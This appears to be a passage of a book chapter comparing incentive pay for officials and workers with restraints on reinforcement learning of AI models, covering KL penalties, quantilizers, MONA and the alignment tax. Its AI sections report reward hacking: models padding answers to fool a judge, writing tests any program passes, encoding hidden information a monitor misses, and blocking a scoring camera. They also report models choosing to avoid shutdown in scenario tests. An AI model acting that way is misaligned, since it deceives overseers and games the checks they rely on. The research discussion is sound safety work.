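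Khan, Khwaja and Olken, in *Tax Farming Redux*, randomly assigned the province's 482 tax areas either to one of three bonus schemes or to a comparison group on ordinary salaries. Under the bonus schemes, each area's team of three officials received on average 30 per cent of the revenue it collected above a benchmark based on past years, and many officials at least doubled their salaries. By the end of the second year, revenue was about 10 per cent higher in the areas with bonuses. Paying salaries alone therefore cost the treasury about 9 per cent of the revenue it could have collected, before subtracting the cost of the bonuses.

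One scheme rewarded only revenue, a second also counted taxpayers' satisfaction and the accuracy of their assessments, and a third let the department judge performance on wider criteria. The first increased revenue the most, by about 14 per cent, and taxpayers were hardly less satisfied than elsewhere. This result runs against the theory of competing tasks, which suggests that the first scheme should have done the most damage to work it did not reward. The second increased revenue less and improved satisfaction only slightly, while the third did no better than the others on anything that Khan and colleagues measured.

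The damage appeared in the bribes. Suppose an owner owes 10,000 rupees in tax and a collector offers to record only 4,000. If the collector is on a salary, the two can share the 6,000 rupees saved. If the collector's team keeps 30 per cent of any extra revenue, hiding the 6,000 costs the team 1,800, which leaves 4,200 to share. The collector will want a larger bribe to make up for the lost bonus. If the risk of exposure outweighs the remaining 4,200 for the pair, they make no deal and the owner pays the full tax.

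Khan and colleagues found signs of both outcomes. Most owners paid no more tax than before, but they reported more frequent bribes, and the going bribe they reported for a property like theirs was 594 rupees, or about 32 per cent, higher than in the comparison areas. This estimate is imprecise. The researchers asked about the going rate because few people would answer a direct question about their own bribes.

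The extra revenue came from a small number of properties. In an average area with bonuses, collectors added or revalued about 180 properties over the two years, compared with 97 in an area without them. More than half of the newly added properties had been standing since before 2011, and the collectors had probably known about them all along. Their owners paid much more tax and did not report the higher bribes.

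The random assignment makes it reasonable to attribute both the extra revenue and the higher bribes to the bonuses. It is less clear whether the public gained. Khan and colleagues' figures imply that the average tax per property rose by about 346 rupees, which is less than the increase in the going bribe. If more than about six in ten owners paid that increase in full, total bribes rose by more than total tax revenue, but the survey can't show how many did.

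When they were on salaries, these collectors visited their areas often and knew the buildings, but some used that knowledge to make private deals. This is closer to drift than to shirking, such as a teacher's absence, and paying them for revenue only partly corrected it.

### Fixed budgets and an official's own aims

Many public agencies have to return any money left at the end of the financial year, so they hurry to spend it, a form of drift that doesn't require bribery. Khalil and colleagues cite a 2005 audit of the US Department of Defense in which 74 of the 75 purchases examined from the end of the previous financial year were hastily planned or improperly funded. The auditors chose which purchases to examine, so the proportion may not be typical. The department had also moved $2 billion of unspent money into a special account, apparently to spend later without Congress noticing.

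Khalil and colleagues use a model to explain how such habits affect the contracts that officials offer to others. A legislature cannot observe what an agency produces, so it gives the official in charge a fixed budget. The official hires a contractor, who spends cX²/2 to produce an output of X. Only the contractor knows whether c is low or high. The official can observe the output, and wants to maximise

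average output + k × average unspent budget.

An official can spend leftover money on purposes that the legislature does not value. The number k measures the temptation to drift in this way. It is 0 for an official who cares only about the service, and 1 for one who values a unit of leftover money as much as a unit of output.

A strong contract requires much more output when the contractor's costs are low than when they are high, and pays more for it. Khalil and colleagues measure a contract's strength by dividing the output required at low cost by the output required at high cost. A strength of one means the contractor does the same job for the same fee in either case.

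An official who is tempted to drift likes strong contracts because they leave money unspent when costs are high. The legislature gets nothing from unspent money, so it gives this official a smaller budget, and she has to cut output. The larger job, which goes to a contractor with low costs, shrinks more than the smaller one because it uses the whole budget. This makes the contract weaker. A dedicated official also offers weak contracts, but because she has no use for unspent money and would rather spend the whole budget on output.

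In one of their examples, Khalil and colleagues set the cost c at 0.1 or 0.15 with equal probability. The table gives the model's solution for these costs when the legislature chooses the best budget for itself. The first row shows a private buyer who can observe output and pay for it directly.

| Who offers the contract | Output if costs are low | Output if costs are high | Strength of contract | Average output | Average spending by the funder |
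|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private buyer | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Official who cares only about output (k = 0) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Official who values leftover money equally (k = 1) | 5.8 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 2.1 |

Both officials offer weaker contracts than the private buyer. After subtracting what it spends, the legislature gains 3.3 from the dedicated official and 2.9 from the official who drifts, while the private buyer gains 3.75. But the dedicated official offers the weakest contracts and still produces a third more than the one who drifts, so judging an agency's motivation by the strength of its contracts would rank these two in the wrong order.

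Weak incentives are also distinct from weak supervision in the model. If the legislature can control how the official uses leftover money, drift becomes less attractive, and the legislature can safely grant a larger budget. Output then rises, and the incentives in the contracts become even weaker. The official welcomes the stricter control if the contractor's costs do not vary much, because the larger budget is then worth more to her than the freedom she loses.

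Khalil and colleagues do not test this theory against data on actual contracts. The argument depends on the legislature being unable to observe output at all. If the legislature can count miles of road or vaccinations, it can tie the budget to them, and the argument is much weaker.

### Officials who disagree with the president

In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) studied whether conflicting aims hurt performance in the US federal government. They matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify which officials belonged to the president's party and which belonged to the other. Political appointees come and go with the president, but career civil servants mostly stay, so at any time many of them work for a president they probably did not vote for.

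The researchers then examined contracts supervised by procurement officers, who buy goods and services for the government. When the presidency changes parties, some officers become politically opposed to the president and others cease to be, so Spenkuch and colleagues could compare the same officer's contracts under presidents of both parties. When officers were opposed to the president, their contracts had longer delays and cost overruns about 8 per cent larger than the average overrun. If contracts normally ran over by 10 per cent of their price, for example, these would run over by 10.8 per cent.

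Lasting differences between officers cannot explain this result, as they could a simple correlation between party and performance. But a new president may also change what officers of each party have to buy, so the evidence is weaker than a random experiment would provide. Spenkuch and colleagues think the most likely explanation is lower morale, with officers caring less about an agency's mission when they dislike the people who set it. If so, the opposed officers made less effort because their aims differed from the president's, rather than using contracts to pursue a rival policy. Drift and shirking are then hard to separate.

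The officers had weak pay incentives and secure jobs under both kinds of president, so these conditions may have allowed the overruns but cannot explain why overruns differed between the two. The study also does not show that a bonus would have removed the difference. A bonus for avoiding overruns might have led officers to agree to higher prices at the start.

### Autonomy and completed projects

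For *Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, Rasul and Rogger (2018) used engineers' independent assessments of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, such as wells and schools, and surveyed how the agencies responsible for them managed their staff. An increase of one standard deviation in staff autonomy was associated with an 18 per cent higher project completion rate, while the same increase in incentives and monitoring was associated with a 14 per cent lower rate. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if weak incentives were the main cause of poor performance in government.

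These are correlations. A government may monitor an agency closely because its projects are failing, or give autonomy to one that has already performed well. Rasul and Rogger compared agencies working on similar projects, which helps, but nobody assigned the management practices at random. Their measure also combines incentives with monitoring, so it cannot show which of the two is harmful, if either is.

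The pattern nevertheless has a plausible explanation. Building a well in a remote district requires decisions that no rule covers, and staff who have to justify each one may choose whatever is easiest to defend. By contrast, a teacher in one of Seva Mandir's schools mainly had to turn up. The two findings are compatible if strong incentives help when the measurable part of the work is nearly all that matters, and do harm when the work depends on judgement. But only the evidence for the first effect comes from a randomised experiment, so the gain from paying for attendance is better established than the harm from monitoring engineers.

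Salaried officials can also have strong incentives beyond their current pay, above all the prospect of promotion. In *Promotions and Productivity*, Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta (2025) ran an experiment with Sierra Leone's health ministry. They varied whether promotion depended on performance, and told some workers how much more they would earn in the higher post. Linking promotion to performance made workers more productive, especially when they expected a large pay rise. Where promotion did not depend on performance, learning about a large rise made them less productive, apparently because they resented being unable to earn it through their work. As with the Rajasthan nurses, performance depended on whether staff had reason to believe that the administration would reward or punish them for their work.

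## What limiting optimisation costs an AI system

Unlike the workers and officials in these studies, a language model (an AI system that answers questions in text) has no effort to withhold. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers, a program gives each one a proxy score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the developer limits this process, the search is narrower, and the model doesn't learn some answers that would have scored higher, including some that really are better.

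The behaviour that most resembles drift is behaviour the model had before reinforcement learning. Developers usually begin reinforcement learning with a model that has learned from a vast amount of text and from examples of good answers. This starting point is the reference policy, where "policy" means a system's tendencies to act one way or another. A restraint that keeps the model close to its reference policy preserves bad habits along with good ones.

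Such habits can last through further training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's early reading about AI affects its later conduct. They trained models from scratch, varying only the training text about AI systems, and then gave them written scenarios with two options, one of which would help an AI system to gain power, avoid shutdown or otherwise serve itself. The model trained on ordinary text chose the self-serving option 45 per cent of the time. When about 1 per cent of the text consisted of added documents about well-behaved AI systems, the rate was 9 per cent. After the same further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the two models chose that option 34 and 9 per cent of the time respectively. These are answers to multiple-choice questions, so they are only indirect evidence of how a model would act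 with real tools.

### Incomplete contracts and incomplete rewards

Developers need restraints because their proxies are imperfect. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares these imperfections to the gaps in contracts. Contracts have gaps because the parties fail to foresee some situations, find others too expensive to write down, and know that a court could not verify others. Rewards have gaps for similar reasons. The designer overlooks a situation, decides that covering it would take too much work, or wants something that no known method can score. For example, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and used the game's score as its reward. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors routine and largely unavoidable, so they think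 developers should look for the best imperfect reward, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also note that an employee has interests of her own, which her employer pays her to put aside, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer. But if the system is trained on a reward that differs from what the designer wants, the two are working towards different things, and each may do well at the other's expense. They argue that this is enough to make the economics of incentives relevant, even for simple systems that can't plot against anyone.

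A model that receives no reward stays as it was. Weak optimisation therefore relies on the reference policy, as a fixed salary relies on an employee's goodwill, and is practical only if the model already gives good answers fairly often.

### The KL penalty

The most common restraint charges the model for moving away from the reference policy. For a given question, the algorithm looks for the policy π that maximises

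average proxy score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the answers y that the trained model gives. It is zero if the model has not changed, and it grows as the model gives answers that the reference policy rarely gave. The number β sets how heavily this change is penalised. Dividing the whole expression by β shows its resemblance to a worker's pay, with 1/β as a piece rate on the proxy and the KL term as the burden of effort. However, the worker really feels that burden, whereas the developer invents the KL penalty and can set it at any level.

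The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the proxy score of answer y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call this policy π*. Substituting it into the objective turns the whole expression into β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, prove a more general version.

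An invented example shows what the formula implies. A model can give three answers to a question. The ordinary answer has a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0, the good answer has 1 and 1, and the exploit, which the proxy wrongly scores highest, has 2 and 0. Only the good answer has any true value, so the average true value equals the share of good answers.

| β | Ordinary answers | Good answers | Exploits | Average proxy score | KL from reference policy |
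|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 89.99% | 10% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.06% | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 45% | 0.3% | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 83% | 12% | 1.07 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01% | 4% | 96% | 1.96 | 8.7 |

Each extra point of proxy score multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1, 148 when it is 0.2 and 22,000 when it is 0.1. The exploit starts out a thousand times rarer than the good answer but scores one point more, so it becomes the more common of the two when β falls below about 0.145 and the multiplier passes 1,000. The best setting is about 0.22, which gives 84 per cent good answers. Setting β at 1 for safety gives 23 per cent, and cutting it to 0.1 gives 4 per cent, which is worse than not training at all. The developer cannot use the proxy score to tell these cases apart, because it rises as β falls throughout the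 table.

Weak pressure does only good here, unlike the tiny bonus in the example of the worker with two tasks.

The formula implies that the penalty can also lower performance when there is no exploit. Suppose the reference policy gives a brilliant answer once in a million times, and that answer scores one point more than every other answer. With β at 0.2, the trained model would still give it only about once in 6,700 times. A penalty strong enough to suppress rare exploits also suppresses rare good answers, because it doesn't depend on whether an answer is good.

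### The rise and fall of true quality

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton demonstrated this pattern in a controlled experiment. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of true human judgement, so that they could compare true quality with the proxy throughout training. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the proxy score kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell. Researchers call this overoptimisation. They now take it as a starting point and study how to reach a higher peak or delay the fall.

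### Measured costs and benefits of the penalty

How much the KL penalty reduces performance depends mainly on how easy the proxy is to exploit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One was a fixed rule that checked the final answer and its format. The other replaced the answer check with a score from a judge, a second language model that could see the correct solution. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model solved, with model size in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

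| Reward | Model size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge | 0.5 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge | 1.5 | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the fixed rule, the penalty lowered the smaller model's performance by about 8 percentage points and the larger one's by almost nothing. Results like this help explain why some recent training recipes omit the penalty when a rule can check the answer. With the judge, the larger model trained without the penalty ended up far worse than before training, and more than 50 points below the same model trained with it. Ackermann and colleagues found that models trained without the penalty filled their answers with brackets and formatting tags, which confused the judge into giving higher scores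 while the mathematics got worse.

Gradient regularisation, the method that Ackermann and colleagues propose, did better than the penalty in all four cases. It discourages training from settling where small changes to the model change the proxy score steeply. The idea is that an exploit often depends on an exact trick, such as a particular string of brackets, and loses its score if anything changes, while a good answer stays good when worded slightly differently. The model can therefore move far from the reference policy as long as it avoids these steep regions. The method needed little extra computation. In one set of experiments, producing the answers took 7.4 seconds a step, and the method lengthened the update that followed from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, adding about 1 per cent to the total.

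Much of the performance lost to the KL penalty may therefore come from how crudely it restrains the model, not from restraint itself. But these models are tiny by current standards. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour an exploit that lies on a broad, flat peak, though they did not see this happen.

The results are similar for tasks with no correct answer. Ackermann and colleagues gave each model a set of everyday instructions and had another AI system judge whether its answers were better than a fixed set of reference answers. A model with 3 billion parameters won 26 per cent of these comparisons before reinforcement learning, 44 per cent after unrestrained training, 53 per cent with a KL penalty and 59 per cent with gradient regularisation. The judging system had also supplied the preferences used to build the proxy, so these percentages measure how well the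 answers matched that system's preferences, which people may not share.

Some restraint is still needed when a rule checks the answers. In a further experiment on harder mathematics, Ackermann and colleagues found that after the first 250 steps of unrestrained training, accuracy rose from 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on the easiest fifth of the problems but fell from 15.2 to 14.3 per cent on the most difficult fifth. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a checker of final answers gives full marks to a lucky guess or to made-up reasoning that ends in the right number.

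The KL penalty also limits performance because it measures distance from a fixed starting point. Standard training separately limits how much the model may change in each step, so the model has to stay close to both its latest version and its original one. As those two versions move apart, fewer changes satisfy both limits. He et al. tried letting the reference point move partway with the model. On questions that tested helpfulness, an AI judge preferred the answers from standard training to the original model's 81 per cent of the time. For two variants with the moving reference, the figures were 88 and 90 per cent. Both variants kept a KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what removing it would do.

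### A restraint on a bad proxy

Even the best restraint in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment did not make up for the unreliable judge. With a KL penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 72 per cent of the problems under the fixed rule but only 56 per cent under the judge. Wang, Liu and Blanchet object more generally that keeping a model close to its starting point limits how far it optimises the proxy but leaves the proxy as wrong as before, and holds back real improvements too. They prefer to change the score itself to allow for the chance that it is wrong.

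Their experiments show that this kind of caution can also go too far. One established approach judges each policy by its value under the worst plausible version of the true reward. Its best gold score in their tests was 0.79, lower than the 1.20 and 1.27 reached by two standard training methods that made no allowance for error in the proxy. Their own method measures how far a policy would fall short of the best alternative under the same version of the reward, and it reached 1.43. Unlike the first approach, which can ignore the proxy's ranking of answers, their method still uses that ranking when hedging against error. All four figures are peaks, which the researchers could identify only because they had a gold score.

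More seriously, the KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy sometimes makes enormous errors. If the exploit in the three-answer example scored 20 instead of 2, more than 99.99 per cent of the trained model's answers would be exploits, even with β at 1, the most cautious setting in the table. The penalty for giving a rare answer grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, so a large enough error outweighs the penalty.

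*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the effect of loosening the KL penalty depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Errors are heavy-tailed if very large ones, though rare, are much more common than under a bell curve. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can raise its average proxy score without limit and be no more useful than the reference policy. It can give wildly overrated answers a tiny fraction of the time and otherwise hardly change, which keeps its KL divergence small. With light-tailed errors, under the theorem's assumptions, loosening the penalty can produce arbitrarily large gains in true value. Kwa and colleagues tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, but they note that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future rewards may have them. A loose penalty can also be unsafe when errors are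 light-tailed. In the original example, the exploit was overrated by only 2 points, and it still dominated the model's output when β was 0.1.

### Quantilizers

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, avoids this problem because it ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. It starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the reference policy's answers. It ranks them by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and chooses among these at random in proportion to their original probabilities. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an exact formula. An action x with trusted probability P(x) receives the probability

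Q(x) = P(x) / q

if it is in the top fraction and zero if it is not, with an adjustment for ties at the boundary.

A guarantee follows in one line. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. If h(x) is the harm that action x does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm = Σ Q(x)h(x) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(x)h(x).

With q at 0.1, a quantilizer causes on average at most ten times as much harm as sampling from the trusted distribution, however badly the proxy misjudges individual actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. An apple picked at random is very likely to be safe, but a search for the apple that scores highest on a faulty measure may find the rotten one.

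In the three-answer example, a quantilizer with q at 0.1 gives the good answer 99.9 per cent of the time and the exploit 0.1 per cent. The best KL penalty gives the good answer only 84 per cent of the time. The quantilizer's results would be the same whether the exploit scored 20 or 20 million. The example favours the quantilizer, however, because good answers happen to make up almost exactly a tenth of the reference policy's output. With q at 0.5, only 20 per cent of the answers would be good. If the reference policy gave good answers once in a thousand times, a q of 0.1 would raise their share to only about 1 per cent. A smaller q would raise it further but weaken the guarantee in proportion.

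The method also needs a trustworthy distribution, and *Embedded Agency* asks where one would come from. Records of human behaviour are an obvious candidate for everyday tasks, but they offer little guidance for work that no human has done. The guarantee also weakens when harm requires several steps. If each of three actions in a row can become ten times as likely, a harmful plan that needs all three can become a thousand times as likely.

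Testing a quantilizer or a KL penalty on weak systems may understate its value. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways in which pursuing a proxy can go wrong, and holds that they tend to appear one after another as optimisation becomes stronger. The mildest is that choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. With stronger optimisation, a system may raise the score by means that do not affect the goal, or reach unusual situations in which the score no longer tracks the goal. Deliberate manipulation of the score tends to come last. A developer who compares restrained and unrestrained versions of a weak system may therefore see the full loss of performance from restraint and hardly any of the benefit.

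### Training that does not look ahead

Plans with several steps are the target of a method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every later reward that it leads to, so a model can learn to set up a trick in one step and profit from it in another. Under the method of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, the training algorithm considers only

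immediate reward + approval

for each action, where the approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually led to. The model can still learn to act with the future in mind, but only in ways that the overseer can recognise as sensible in advance. It gains nothing from preparing a trick whose point the overseer doesn't see.

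In the most realistic of three experiments, a language model received a programming problem, wrote test cases for it and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned rewards for tests that were valid and correct and for a program that passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so almost any program would pass. Its measured reward rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did much better on the separate tests. The fixed salary in the two-task example produced the same reversal.

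In the other two tests, ordinary training also taught the systems to cheat. A model that assessed loan applications learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes, in a code that a monitor would miss. A simple program that moved blocks on a grid learned to block the camera that kept count so that it could score twice. MONA prevented both tricks. Farquhar and colleagues designed all three tasks so that a trick was available and ordinary training would find it. The results show that the method can work, but give little evidence of how much performance would be lost in tasks where no trick exists.

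Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance, because some excellent strategies make no sense to an observer in advance. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, one of its moves looked like a blunder to expert players until later in the game. An overseer would not have approved it. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. When the reward is imperfect, a baffling action that scores well may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and people often can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the dangers of those systems too limited to justify the lost performance. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as flattering the user.

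*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, where MONA was developed, compares this approach with making a system optimise less hard while it is in use, as a quantilizer does. The report expects that weaker optimisation would reduce performance significantly and would not be worth it, because it weakens a system's planning in every task, even those with nothing to exploit. Shortening the horizon, by contrast, should leave performance on short tasks intact. This is a forecast by a developer with an interest in keeping its systems capable, but the reasoning fits the calculations above, since a restraint reduces performance least when it applies only where exploits are likely.

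### Measuring the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability, time or money lost in making a system safer. It overlaps with the performance lost by limiting optimisation, but the two are different. Most estimates of the tax measure what a model forgets when developers train it to refuse harmful requests. That training adds an objective, whereas a KL penalty limits how strongly the model is optimised for an existing one. The penalty can reduce what the model learns in the current stage of training, but it can also lower the alignment tax, because a model that stays close to its starting point forgets less of what it learned earlier.

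Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. They gave extra safety training to two widely used open models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), using two methods. One trained on examples of good answers, and the other, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trained on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the points lost, calculated from their scores. A minus sign means a gain.

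| Test | Llama, examples | Llama, DPO | Qwen, examples | Qwen, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 10.2 | 26.1 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| Language tasks with misleading wording (AdvGLUE) | 4.4 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 3.0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 1.1 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA) | −1.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Helpful, honest and harmless choices (HHH) | −1.3 | 8.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
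| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Average of the six | 2.3 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The performance lost to safety training depends on the method, the model and the ability tested. DPO reduced Llama's performance more than the other method did, but reduced Qwen's less. Safety training barely lowered scores on tests of academic knowledge, but it made Llama much worse at following instructions.

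Part of the variation in lost performance reflects how much safety each model gained. On a test of resisting harmful requests, DPO raised Llama's score from 57 to 98 but Qwen's only from 45 to 64. Qwen also lost less performance, so the two losses are hard to compare without considering the safety gains.

Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce the performance loss by removing from each safety update the part that would harm performance on a small sample of general tasks. For Llama with DPO, this cut the average loss from 9.0 points to 0.1. The model then scored 86 instead of 98 for resisting harmful requests, so some of the improvement came from giving up safety, though the model did better on another safety test. The method also lengthens training. When the models were trained with examples, an ordinary run took 1 hour 49 minutes and the modified one 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing general material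 into the safety training, a common alternative, took 4 hours 5 minutes. A developer can thus avoid some of the loss in capability by using more computing time, which an estimate based only on test scores will miss.

The starting point also matters. Sun and colleagues began with models that their makers had already finished training, so they measured the cost of one more round. Tice and colleagues compared models trained on different text from the beginning, and found that adding the documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the average score on seven common tests by at most 4 points. Their figure isn't directly comparable with the averages in the table, because the interventions, tests and baselines were different.

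Some of the smaller differences may be chance. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers test language models, cites a review of 445 articles on such tests, only 16 per cent of which used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. It also cites an analysis of 60 popular tests that found 29 highly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together to tell them apart. On a saturated test, safety training could do real damage that hardly shows in the score.

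## How competition between firms changes the strength of incentives

The losses described so far arise within a single organisation, but competition can make them matter more or less. A firm competes for customers, who may not notice the work that doesn't count towards its employees' pay. It also competes for staff, who may leave if another employer offers them more for what they produce.

### Bidding for able staff

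*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) studies the effects of firms competing for staff whose talent they cannot see. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, a larger bonus for measured work, such as sales, draws effort away from unmeasured work, such as avoiding reckless risks or helping colleagues.

If firms could recognise talent, they would set the bonus at the efficient rate, the one that creates the most value, and compete for able people by raising salaries. But when they can't tell who is able, a high salary attracts everyone, while a high bonus appeals mainly to able people, who expect to earn more of it. Firms therefore use bonuses to sort applicants, which pushes the bonus above the efficient rate.

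An example with made-up numbers, worked out from Bénabou and Tirole's equations, shows how this happens. A unit of effort on either task is worth 30 to the firm. An able worker produces 15 units of measured output before making any special effort, and a less able one produces 6. If a worker puts effort a into the unmeasured task and b into the measured one, the burden is

a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2.

The worker also gets satisfaction worth 15 from each unit of unmeasured effort. With a bonus of y per unit of measured effort, the worker chooses unmeasured effort a and measured effort b so that a + b/2 = 15 and b + a/2 = y. A bonus of 15 maximizes total value (revenue plus satisfaction minus the burden of effort) and leads the worker to put 10 units of effort into each task.

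Competition drives profits to zero, so workers receive everything they bring in. At the efficient bonus, a less able worker brings in 780 and receives 240 in bonuses and a salary of 540. An able worker brings in 1,050, so a firm that could identify able workers could pay each of them 375 in bonuses and a salary of 675. But if a firm advertised that salary, less able workers would apply too, and the firm would lose 135 on each of them.

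The firm can avoid this by offering able workers a bonus of 24 and a salary of only 342. Able workers prefer this offer to the usual contract. A less able worker who took it would earn 1,014, well above 780, but would have to work so much harder that the offer would be no better than the usual contract.

| Labour market | Worker | Bonus per unit | Unmeasured effort | Measured output | Total value |
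|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing firms that can see talent | Able | 15 | 10 | 25 | 1,050 |
| Competing firms that cannot | Able | 24 | 4 | 37 | 996 |
| Competing firms that cannot | Less able | 15 | 10 | 16 | 780 |
| A single employer that cannot | Able | 15 | 10 | 25 | 1,050 |
| A single employer that cannot | Less able | 10.5 | 13 | 10 | 766.5 |

With the steeper bonus, an able worker's effort on the unmeasured task falls from 10 to 4. The firm's revenue from that worker still rises by 180, because measured output rises so much. But the burden of effort rises by 144 and the satisfaction from unmeasured work falls by 90, so total value falls by 54. The loss would be greater if neglecting the unmeasured task also harmed outsiders, for example by making a bank more likely to need a public rescue.

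A firm that returned to a weaker bonus would have to raise salaries to keep its able staff. Less able workers would then want those salaries, so the firm would have to pay them more as well. In this example, paying them more would cost the firm more than it gained from the weaker bonus if at least 57 per cent of workers are less able. If the share is lower, a firm could profit by offering the weaker bonus.

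### An employer without rivals

A single employer has the opposite problem. Its workers have no better job to go to, so it tries to pay them as little as they will accept. It can do this with less able workers by lowering their salary. This is harder with able workers, because they can always take the contract meant for less able ones and collect the bonus on the 9 extra units they produce. With a bonus of 15 per unit, they would be 135 better off than their less able colleagues.

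The employer can reduce this advantage by cutting the less able workers' bonus. If 60 per cent of workers are less able, the most profitable bonus rate for them is 10.5. Able workers then keep an advantage of only 94.5, but less able workers produce too little measured output. The average loss of value per worker is 8.1, compared with 21.6 under competition.

Competition does not always do more harm. For workers with this kind of burden, Bénabou and Tirole's (2015) slides for *Bonus Culture* show that it does so if

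r/2 + √r < (γ / (1 − γ²)) × (A / Δθ).

Here r is the ratio of able to less able workers, γ is how strongly the two tasks compete for effort (0.5 in the example), A is the value of a unit of unmeasured effort, and Δθ is the difference in talent. In the example, the left side is about 1.15 and the right side is about 2.22. If the unmeasured task is worth nothing, the right side is zero and competition does no harm, because no value is lost when workers neglect that task.

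Most labour markets lie between these extremes. The slides describe two employers at opposite ends of a line, with workers living between them who must pay to travel to either one. When travel is very costly, each employer acts almost as if it were the only one and keeps the bonus of less able workers too low. As travel gets cheaper, this bonus rises to the efficient rate. If travel becomes cheaper still, the bonus for able workers starts to rise above the efficient rate. Total value is therefore highest with moderate competition.

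This result depends on workers differing in talent. When workers are equally productive at the measured task but differ in how much they care about the unmeasured one, Bénabou and Tirole find that competition either improves matters or makes no difference. The result also requires talent to stay hidden, which seems less plausible for people with long careers. Bénabou and Tirole reply that outside employers often can't see how well someone did in a previous job, and that each stage of a career calls for different abilities, so a good trader may be a poor manager.

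### Pay after competition increases

More competition for customers could strengthen or weaken incentives. When customers switch easily, a small improvement in a firm's costs or quality wins it more business, so effort is worth more to the firm. But competition also lowers prices, which makes each customer worth less. The threat of bankruptcy may also motivate managers without any bonus.

Cuñat and Guadalupe (2005), in *How Does Product Market Competition Shape Incentive Contracts?*, tested how competition changes the strength of incentives, using data on 22,183 British manufacturing firms, some with only five employees. In 1996 the pound rose by about 20 per cent, which few firms could have predicted. Foreign goods became cheaper in Britain and British exports became more expensive abroad, so competition increased more in industries that traded heavily abroad than in those that traded little.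 Cuñat and Guadalupe estimated how closely pay followed each firm's performance and compared how this changed in the two kinds of industry.

After the pound rose, both the highest-paid director and the other directors in the more exposed industries had pay that was more sensitive to performance and a smaller fixed part. The effect on ordinary workers was weaker and mostly not statistically significant. A general trend towards performance pay cannot explain these results if the trend was the same in more and less exposed industries. Cuñat and Guadalupe had data on earnings but not on contracts, so they could not tell whether firms introduced new bonus schemes or made existing ones steeper.

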